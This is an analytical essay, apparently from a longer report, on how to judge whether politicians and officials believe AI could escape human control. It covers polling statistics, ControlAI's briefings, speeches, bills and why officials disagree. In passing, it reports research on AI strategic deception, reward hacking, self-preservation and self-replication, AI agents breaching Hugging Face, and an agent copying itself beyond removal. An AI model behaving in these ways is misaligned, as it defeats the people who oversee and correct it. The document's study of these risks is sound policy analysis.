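| US state legislators' offices, 2021–22 | 129 of 7,355 invited (2%) | Risks and regulation | 73% called social and ethical risks a major concern |
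| Ohio legislators, March 2026 | 40 of 132 members (30%) | Using and regulating AI | 38% were undecided about more AI in government |
| US federal policymakers and senior staff, 2026 | 2,060 | Using AI | 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic |
| Congressional aides | Sample size not given | Who should regulate | 57% wanted both federal and state rules |
| US local officials, published 2021 | 690 | Adopting AI | Both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters |

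None of these results shows how many office-holders think AI could escape human control.

Members of the European Parliament have discussed the danger at public events, but their remarks cannot show how common such concern is in Parliament, as a survey could. In February 2026, some of them met Stuart Russell and campaigners in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, Brando Benifei said that loss of control was a real threat, and Ondřej Kolář called AI "a great servant but a terrible master". PauseAI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and politicians who attend a campaign group's meeting are probably more worried than those who stay away.

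Security officials are even harder to survey, because many cannot discuss their work with a pollster. Outsiders mostly hear from the heads of the services, whose speeches reveal little about what their officers believe. In his annual lecture in late 2025, for example, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

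### What a poll of 100 MPs can show

Suppose a pollster chooses 100 of the 650 MPs at random, all 100 answer, and half say they worry about losing control of AI. To estimate how far this result might be from the share of all MPs who worry, the pollster calculates the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who are worried and n is the number of answers. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, 9.8 points.

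That formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the population. But 100 MPs are about 15% of the Commons, so the pollster can multiply the margin by a finite-population correction, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the total number of MPs and n is the number polled. The correction is √(550/649), or about 0.92, which cuts the margin to 9.0 points. The true share of worried MPs is therefore probably between 41% and 59%.

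If YouGov's 108 MPs had been a random sample, the same calculation would put the share of all MPs who felt optimistic between 35% and 53%, and the share who felt they understood AI's implications between 16% and 30%. These ranges are wide, but even the top of the second would mean that most MPs did not feel they understood AI's implications.

MPs choose whether to answer a survey, and this can skew the result by far more than the margin of error. Suppose that 200 MPs worry about loss of control and 450 do not, and a pollster invites them all. The worried MPs find the survey more interesting, so one in four of them replies, compared with one in nine of the others. The pollster gets 50 answers from each group and reports that 50% of MPs are worried. The true figure is 31%, so the poll is off by 19 points, more than twice its margin of error.

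More answers would not necessarily help. If both groups became twice as likely to reply, the pollster would have 200 answers and a margin of error of about 6 points, but would still announce 50%.

Pollsters often try to correct for this by matching their sample to the whole population. Appraise describes its 108 MPs as representative of the make-up of the Commons. Jacobson and colleagues found that their respondents resembled all state legislators in sex and length of service, though more of them were Republicans. These comparisons cannot show whether people interested in AI were more likely to answer. When only 2% of those invited reply to a survey about AI, many of the respondents are probably interested in the subject.

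Results broken down by party can be even weaker evidence. In the Ohio poll, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation. The published percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% was probably one Democrat.

### ControlAI's briefings

Some of the most direct evidence comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

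García Martínez estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of the lawmakers briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

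One in three of the parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's campaign after the briefing. García Martínez noticed that parliamentarians rarely tell visitors a meeting was a waste of time, so ControlAI looked for more tangible signs of interest, such as introductions to colleagues or offers to sponsor an event. This was sensible, although a politician can do either as a favour.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staff, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it, García Martínez reported in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. They included Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The support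 of former ministers is interesting because they know what officials tell governments in private. But they also risk less by speaking out, since they no longer have to defend government policy.

By 5 May 2026 the list had 125 names. An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by a user called lgonza, found that 93 of them were members of the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed.

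The assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It credited ControlAI, which had roughly three full-time staff, with recruiting about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, recruited 87 MPs in about a year with the help of political insiders. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year.

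ControlAI's rate depends on when the campaign began. The assessment starts counting in December 2024, but García Martínez wrote that the briefings began in September. Counting from September would reduce the rate to about 75 a year, which would still be fast but slower than the People's Pledge.

The assessment is not independent either. Its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. They disclosed this and acknowledged that signatures are not policy changes, but still concluded that ControlAI deserved more funding.

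### What does a signature show?

A signature shows that a parliamentarian was willing to be publicly associated with a warning about extinction. That makes it more informative than a polite conversation, but signing the statement commits signatories to less than it may seem to.

The statement never mentions AI escaping human control, and a legislator could sign it for other reasons. It begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction, which a signatory can accept without sharing their view. It then warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Someone could believe that because a hostile state might use them. Finally, it asks Britain to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which a Labour MP could support simply because the promise was in the party's manifesto.

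The way ControlAI presents its case matters too. García Martínez advises campaigners to show parliamentarians the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, rather than open by asserting that AI could cause extinction. Politicians have good reason to defer to experts on technical questions, as they do on vaccines. But an MP who relies mainly on the names may lose confidence after meeting equally eminent experts who disagree.

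Stories about AI were as persuasive as expert information in an experiment with American state legislators (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). A vivid briefing might therefore win support without helping the listener understand much of the evidence.

If ControlAI briefed 100 parliamentarians and 34 signed, which is close to the rate García Martínez reported, two very different groups could have produced that result. In one, 20 of the 100 believe that loss of control is a serious danger, and 14 of them sign. Another 20 sign without believing it, out of politeness, party loyalty or dislike of technology companies, so 41% of the signatories are believers. In the other group, 30 believe it and 27 of them sign, along with seven of the 70 who don't, so 79% of the signatories are believers.

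The number of signatures is therefore not a measure of how many signatories believe the warning. Their later actions are better evidence. The assessment counted 20 public statements about extinction risk that came from ControlAI's briefings, so at most 20 of the 125 signatories, or fewer than one in six, had made such a statement of their own. Some of the others may have worked on the problem quietly.

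The list also reveals little about ministers, whom ControlAI rarely meets. The assessment found about one documented ministerial meeting with ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 on AI with industry or its supporters.

### Speeches

In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords that superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity". According to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), he also thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech. A count of alarming phrases in Parliament would therefore partly measure ControlAI's work. Lord Fairfax may well have believed what he said, and many politicians get help with speeches without disclosing it.

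AI also writes some speeches. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record from two Congresses through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified 25% of the documents submitted over the most recent three months as AI-generated. Decker also found that AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than others, even after accounting for the legislator's ideology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that members and their staff also use AI to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. A chatbot may therefore have written a senator's well-phrased question about rogue AI, though the senator still chose to ask it.

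Researchers can show which subjects get attention by analysing large numbers of speeches or bills. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical arguments as especially prominent in American debates about AI policy. Grossmann's *Making AI policy* describes research by Heonuk Ha that sorted congressional AI bills into themes including innovation, security, data governance and healthcare. Such categories can obscure concern about loss of control, because a bill about escaped AI agents could be counted under security along with bills about Chinese spies.

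A study of how often legislators raise loss of control can't rely only on searching for the word "control", which also appears in debates about drones, export restrictions and censorship. Researchers could first record whether the danger described in each passage comes from a person misusing AI, a system working as intended or a system acting against its users' wishes. They could then record whether the speaker was quoting someone else, asking about the danger, asserting that it was real or proposing to do something about it. Two people should classify each passage separately, so that the results don't depend on one reader's judgment.

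In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a low-profile discussion of AI while the rest of Congress debated surveillance powers and a war with Iran. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether people in the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to a news story reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). He had little publicity to gain from the question, so it is better evidence of real worry than the same words would be at a televised hearing. But he didn't say what he thought the answer was.

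Other members that day worried about leaks of government data, fake pornography and energy use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. That would be a kind of loss of control, but he seems to have been worried about military effectiveness rather than human survival. Robert Atkinson, a guest who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was "going to kill us" but still wanted serious federal funding for safety research.

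### Bills and votes

Introducing a bill takes more effort than giving a speech, but it can still be weak evidence of what an MP believes, because an MP whose bill is very unlikely to pass will probably never have to live with its consequences. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI had drawn up the text, and private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. Sobel probably does care about the subject, since he also proposed the amendment on shutting down data centres.

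Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* found, in a survey apparently from early 2024, that only 13% of senior congressional aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, while 82% expected it to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's powers. A member could therefore propose strict AI rules in 2024 with little risk that they would take effect.

None of the main congressional bills on loss of control had passed by December 2026, but this does not show that members disbelieve the warning. Party leaders, a crowded timetable or a dispute about state powers can also stop a bill.

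Votes are also an unclear guide to what legislators believe. *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* (Jackson, 2025) suggests that the 99 senators who rejected the ban on state AI laws might have had "99 different reasons" for doing so.

Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and wanted proof that it was not. Some legislators denied that there was a problem. The sponsor then emphasised transparency and dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased. The amended bill passed unanimously, but the vote was a poor measure of legislators' concern about racial bias.

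Supporters of AI laws can also win over a colleague who considers loss of control science fiction by talking about hackers or children instead. This may be good politics, but it makes the final vote much weaker evidence of what legislators believe. The provisions a sponsor refuses to give up during negotiations are often better evidence. New York's legislators, for example, kept the clause on evading control, which costs companies almost nothing, but gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models.

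### How to weigh costly actions

To tell whether legislators or officials believe a warning, one has to compare what they did with what they would probably have done without believing it. The comparison is easier when the act required the person to give something up, specifically addressed loss of control, and brought little political reward.

Suppose that 20 of 100 legislators believe that AI could escape human control. Six of them defy their party leaders to vote for a law that would let the government shut down dangerous systems. Two of the other 80 do the same for unrelated reasons. Six of the eight who defied their leaders, or 75%, hold the belief, compared with 20% of all the legislators, so voting for the law against party leaders is strong evidence of belief.

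But 14 of the remaining 92 legislators, or 15%, also believe the warning. Someone who knew only that a legislator had not defied the leadership should lower the estimated chance that the legislator believes it only slightly, from 20% to 15%. Taking a political risk can be good evidence that an official believes the warning, even when inaction is poor evidence that an official does not.

The same reasoning can help with real cases, although nobody knows the exact probabilities.

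| Act | What did it cost? | Could something else explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu signed the 2023 extinction statement and later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act | Some risk of ridicule in 2023, then time and effort | He could have signed out of concern about misuse, but his bill specifically covers loss of control |
| British ministers kept paying for research on controlling AI in 2025 | Public money, at a time when they wanted to talk about growth | They may have wanted to keep expert staff and influence over AI companies |
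| Peter Kyle called loss of control potentially catastrophic in a February 2025 speech | Very little | The subject suited an audience at a security conference |
| President Trump cancelled the signing of a voluntary testing order in May 2026 | Some embarrassment | He could believe the warning and still fear China more |

Lieu's record is the most persuasive of these because he acted early and kept going. The assessment of ControlAI found no other sitting legislator who had signed a public statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began.

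As Britain's technology secretary, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs", as García Martínez quotes him. But the bill he had promised for that year never appeared. He may have been sincere but failed to persuade the rest of the government, whose support he needed to pass a law. The speech is weak evidence of what he believed, and even weaker evidence of what the government believed.

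An institution can also act on a warning that most of its members don't believe. A small group of convinced officials may run a testing programme while their ministers hardly think about the warning. The British funding is therefore evidence that somebody in government took the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that the whole cabinet did.

### Why officials may hide or exaggerate their concern

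Some officials worry more than they admit. A legislator may fear looking foolish, and a minister is expected to defend government policy in public. An intelligence officer may be unable to say what caused the worry. The MPs and staff who predicted that nobody would sign ControlAI's statement overestimated their colleagues' reluctance. If enough politicians make this mistake, each may keep quiet because the others are quiet.

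Others may believe the warning but see no point in talking about it. García Martínez met people who doubted that governments could manage powerful AI when they had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. At the April roundtable, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put "common sense guardrails" in place, a view that could lead even a very worried person to do nothing.

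Politicians and others also have reasons to exaggerate their concern. ControlAI's polling found that 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and García Martínez shows such results to parliamentarians, who respond to public opinion. A politician can therefore win approval by sounding alarmed. Rivals of the AI companies, opponents of data centres and critics of the government can also use warnings about losing control of AI for their own purposes.

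Party politics affects how credible a statement is. Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI policy became more partisan as each side tied it to familiar disputes. Since President Trump called AI's risks a hoax, Republicans have had more to lose by voicing concern, so their concern is more credible. Democrats risk much less by disagreeing with Trump. For the same reason, a Republican's silence or mockery is now weaker evidence of disbelief than it was in 2023.

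### Questions for a better survey

A good survey would have to find out whether office-holders understand the warning, how likely they think it is, and what they would give up to reduce the danger. It could ask:

1. What worries you most about AI, if anything?
2. Which of these would you call a loss of control over AI: a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus; a commander lets a drone choose its own targets; an AI agent copies itself to other computers and engineers cannot remove it; most office workers lose their jobs?
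3. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that by the end of 2036 an AI system will be operating outside anyone's control, and that regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible?
4. What percentage of your colleagues do you think would answer 10% or more to the previous question?
5. Would you vote for compulsory independent tests for this danger if they delayed your country's new AI models by six months?
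6. Would you still do so if China did not require similar tests?
7. What have you done in office during the past year because of this danger?

The open question has to come first, because any mention of AI escaping control would suggest the idea to respondents. The second question would detect the kind of confusion that led Senator Blumenthal to treat a warning about extinction as a warning about jobs. The fourth could reveal whether legislators underestimate each other's concern. In the fifth, pollsters could give different people different delays, such as one month or a year, to find out how long a delay they would accept. They could also check some answers to the last question against public records.

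Pollsters could also ask legislators and officials whether they agree with the 2023 statement on extinction, so that their answers can be compared with those of other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the statement's exact wording at a Harvard event. It reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But the statement is too vague to replace a question about loss of control.

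Anonymity would encourage honest answers, but politicians might still worry about leaks. One solution is to give half the respondents a list of four opinions and the other half the same list plus "AI could escape human control". Each person reports only how many of the opinions they hold, so nobody has to admit to holding the extra one. If the second group's average is 0.3 higher, about 30% of that group probably hold the extra opinion.

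This method needs many respondents. With 100 MPs and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error could be nearly 40 percentage points. With the 2,060 people in Penta Group's survey, it would be about 9 points.

Money would be better spent on reaching people who ignore the first invitation. A pollster could choose 50 of them at random, ask again in person, and compare their answers with those of the people who replied the first time. Pollsters could also add a few questions to existing polls. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) surveyed 85 senior congressional staff, who often know more about a bill than the member they work for. Pollsters should report staff and members' answers separately, since an aide may not share the member's view.

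ControlAI could also test its briefings. It could randomly choose 50 of its next 100 parliamentarians to brief first. An independent pollster could question all 100 before the briefings began and again six months later, before the other 50 were briefed. With groups this small, only a large difference would be convincing. But if the briefed group still put the probability of losing control of AI much higher than the unbriefed group did, and would accept a longer delay to prevent it, politeness would be an unlikely explanation.

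## Why do officials who hear the same warning disagree?

President Trump and Senator Josh Hawley are both Republicans, and they had the same news about OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. By the end of September, Trump had called AI's risks a hoax and Hawley had held a hearing on them. No poll explains such differences, but the usual explanations can be tested against what officials have said and done since 2023.

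Officials can disagree about whether AI could escape human control and about what to do if it could. At the Security Council in September 2026, neither Michael Kratsios nor Ed Miliband disputed the danger, but they wanted opposite responses. An explanation that fits one kind of disagreement may therefore fit the other poorly.

### The experts disagree too

Experts gave senators opposite views of the danger at Chuck Schumer's forum in December 2023. If officials disagree because experts do, an official's view should depend on which experts he or she has met, and officials who hear both sides should be unsure. Jake Sullivan got conflicting answers from experts and found the question imponderable, which fits this explanation well.

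The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. Some sceptics think AI will never develop the abilities needed to escape human control. Others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Surveys of AI researchers can support either side. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Deliberate harm by criminals and others came first with 11%, followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and lost jobs.

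The survey question can't show that researchers dismiss the warning, though an official could quote the 3% as proof. A researcher who sees a one in ten chance of catastrophe may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also leaves out worries about alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately, at 4%. They did the survey in June and July 2024, two years before the breach at Hugging Face.

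An earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. The two surveys' results are compatible, but a minister who sees only one will get a misleading picture.

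Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to find out why they disagree about AI's risks. Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other treating it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks.

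In Field's survey, the least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to protect itself, because it cannot achieve the goal once switched off. Another term, "scalable oversight", means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

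Some sceptics may not have met the arguments. But the link between knowing the arguments and worrying about AI may also run the other way, because people who already worry have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, which would produce some of the link on its own. The link was also weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks were overstated.

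Field also gave each respondent a short text, such as Stuart Russell's case for concern or a news article that avoided the subject. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Respondents read for only a few minutes, but the result is a reason to doubt that one good briefing would settle the disagreement.

### How good is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They checked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six properties "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), agency, learning the wrong goal, persuasion and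 self-preservation.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws. The rating is not an estimate of probability, so it does not mean "unlikely". They found the evidence on self-replication contradictory and rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

The last rating is surprising, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are taking a test. The two reviews differ partly because Uuk and colleagues also looked for self-knowledge, and a model may describe itself correctly only because it has memorised facts from its training data. An official can therefore find different answers in two careful reviews that use the same name for an ability but define it differently.

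No study in the review gave strong evidence that its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that any responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could, since researchers can't let a model loose on the internet to see whether it escapes. An official who insists on such proof is in effect waiting for an accident. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it does not include the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later.

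The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. His employer would probably have preferred a stronger finding, which makes the modest one more credible.

Expert disagreement lets officials respectably hold either view, but it doesn't explain very well which officials hold which view. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic could read the same Safety Report. The Americans who most firmly oppose new rules, such as Kratsios and House Speaker Mike Johnson, seldom rely on sceptical scientists and are more likely to talk about China.

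### What changes when AI is a weapon

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in May 2025 that the winner of the AI race would "dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily". Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* also describes a podcast on which he asked Elon Musk about the risk of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk put the risk at 20% within a decade. Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese".

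The preference makes sense for robots that obey their owners. Robots that were annihilating humanity would kill Americans too, whoever had built them. Cruz had asked about loss of control and answered a question about China. The reasoning behind that switch has four steps:

1. The most powerful AI will give its owner a decisive advantage.
2. China is close behind, so it could become that owner.
3. Precautions take time, which makes a Chinese victory more likely.
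4. Precautions are therefore dangerous.

The first step in the argument assumes that the AI's owner will control it. None of the later steps will lead an official who accepts this assumption to consider that the owner might not.

Suppose an American official must decide whether to require safety tests that would delay the leading companies. The tests would raise China's chance of building the most powerful AI first from 10% to 20%. The official thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as an American system escaping human control. If American AI is certain to stay under control, the tests double the chance of disaster.

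Suppose that an untested American system has a 30% chance of escaping, which the tests would cut to 10%. Without the tests, the chance of disaster is 10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%, or 37%. With them, it is 20% plus 10% of the remaining 80%, or 28%. If the tests always remove two-thirds of the risk of escape, they lower the chance of disaster whenever the risk of escape without them exceeds about 16%. Two officials could agree about China and still vote differently because one puts that risk at 5% and the other at 30%.

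They could also disagree about how much time the tests would take. Senator Mark Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that America could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China. In the example, he would dispute that the tests would raise China's chances from 10% to 20%. If they raised China's chances only to 11%, the tests would be worthwhile even if the risk of escape were just 2%.

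People who think of AI as a weapon can still support restraint if they believe it also threatens the country that owns it. On this view, winning the race would not protect a country, and an accident in a rival's laboratory could be as dangerous as an attack by that rival. Both countries would gain from limits if each could check that the other was keeping to them. Mark Beall made a version of this argument to the House China committee when he described a second race, of humanity against time.

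Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar also borrowed from nuclear policy. Their bill to ban superintelligence includes prison sentences for offenders. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares these to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Ritchie Torres had drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear history, calling for the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

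### What changes when AI is like the internet

In the same interview with Fox Business, Cruz compared AI with the internet in the early 1990s. He said that President Clinton and Congress regulated the internet lightly while Europe was heavy-handed, and that the American economy, once about the same size as Europe's, is now 50% larger. He credited the internet and shale gas for the difference.

Somebody who sees AI this way can treat loss of control as a product defect. Companies should then test for it, fix it and pay for any damage, as Hawley's plan to punish developers for their agents' hacking would require. The same person could also leave the problem for later, reasoning that nobody writes rules for a fault that has not yet appeared in any product. British ministers came close to this second position in early 2026, when they wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use.

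Both responses rely on learning from accidents. Carmakers could improve brakes because each crash killed a few people and left engineers a wreck to study. The same method could work for AI agents that break into one company's computers, but it would fail if the first serious accident were irreversible. The internet is therefore a good precedent only for someone who has already ruled out such an accident.

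These comparisons don't determine what officials believe, and officials who stress the race can still worry about losing control. Nathaniel Moran insisted in 2025 that America had to win the AI race, then co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act a year later. Cruz compared AI with both an arms race and the internet in a single interview, and used both comparisons to argue for light regulation. Politicians probably sometimes choose the comparison that suits a policy they already want.

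### Security agencies look for enemies

An intelligence analyst who finds an intruder in a power company's network will want to know which government or gang sent it, what they are after and how to deter them. If the intruder is an AI agent that escaped from a company's test, no foreign government is behind it and there is nobody to threaten with sanctions. The evidence the analyst needs is probably in the developer's training records, and intelligence agencies do not usually collect such records in their own country.

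If this explanation is right, security agencies will study what enemies could do with AI and leave misaligned systems to others. President Biden's 2024 memorandum fits, because it assigned testing for misuse to the National Security Agency and left autonomous behaviour to a civilian institute. Trump's order of June 2026 covered only hacking ability. Many officials likewise told the Harris brothers that handling the risks was another department's job.

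But White House staff wrote the memorandum and the order, so they may reflect a president's priorities rather than an agency's habits. Some security officials have also considered threats other than the usual enemies. The head of MI5 warned in 2025 of AI that might evade human oversight, and Trump's task force, led by the director of national intelligence, asked for a report on "model control".

No published study has tested this explanation inside a security agency. The closest research, by Jacobson and colleagues, examines AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They describe "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new subject to whichever established policy field makes legislation easiest to pass. That field brings its own experts, assumptions and existing disputes. By the same logic, cybersecurity officials who are given responsibility for loss of control can be expected to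 treat it as a kind of hacking. This is only an analogy, because a state legislature debating software for courts is very different from the NSA.

### Distrust of the people giving the warning

In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance called AI companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans should not be scared (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). He also criticised developers for demanding global governance while they continued to build advanced systems (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026).

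Vance's complaint has some force. A company that says its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power, and people who sincerely believed the warning might be expected to stop building it. But in *Frankenstein* the creature does escape its maker, so while the comparison is a good reason to be angry with the companies, it is a poor reason to let them manage the danger themselves.

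Two weeks later, Vance dismissed the idea that AI could become like Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator* films that seizes nuclear weapons. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he also warned of significant cybersecurity risks from frontier models. The AI companies have warned about those risks too, so distrust of the companies cannot be his only reason for rejecting their warnings about losing control of AI.

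If distrust were the main obstacle, people who aren't selling AI should be more persuasive. Andy Burnham spoke of a dangerous tipping point the day after the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to him, which supports this. There is less support from American officials. In 2025, the US representative at the UN Security Council dismissed existential risks at a meeting where Yoshua Bengio, who does not run an AI company, had warned about them.

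Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly in protest, has no AI product to sell either. He told Hawley's subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI to explain what it was doing. Hawley still said he was unsure whether AI would ever cause human extinction.

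Officials who distrust the AI companies also disagree about how to respond. Vance opposes the rules the companies ask for, Hawley wants to punish them for the damage their agents do, and Sanders wants to ban their most ambitious product.

### Party, money and voters

Party explained little of the disagreement about the danger itself among the state legislators surveyed in 2021 and 2022. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried, although Democrats were much keener on formal regulation.

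Some Republicans have not adopted Trump's view of the risks, though they have had more reason to since he called them a hoax. Nine days after he did, Todd Young asked for formal talks with AI developers, and Hawley held his hearing the following week. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon, a right-wing broadcaster, both featured at a conference that month. Max Tegmark, the professor in the headline, said concern was finally breaking through in Washington, though as a campaigner he had a reason to say so. Democrats have also disagreed with each other. For example, Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's bill in California.

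AI companies are spending much more on lobbying than they used to. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). From July to September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

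Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to allied political groups before the midterms. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, received much of the attention. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, backed significantly by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

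AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so opponents of regulation gained little from his defeat.

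Public First spends money in support of AI regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safety, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Donors also tend to choose candidates who already agree with them, so a recipient who votes against AI rules has not necessarily changed position for the money.

The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the congressional plans of 2023 and 2024 had stalled and the Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws, so donations to these networks cannot explain either event. Lobbying began earlier and might have helped stall the congressional plans, but companies also lobby about chips, data centres and government contracts, and the totals don't show how much they spent on safety rules. The first good test of the donations' effect will come in 2027,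 when the winning candidates start voting.

Voters are uneasy about AI, but mostly not about losing control of it. In a poll for the Institute for Family Studies report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36% of American voters called AI a big threat, 35% found it concerning and 8% found it exciting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

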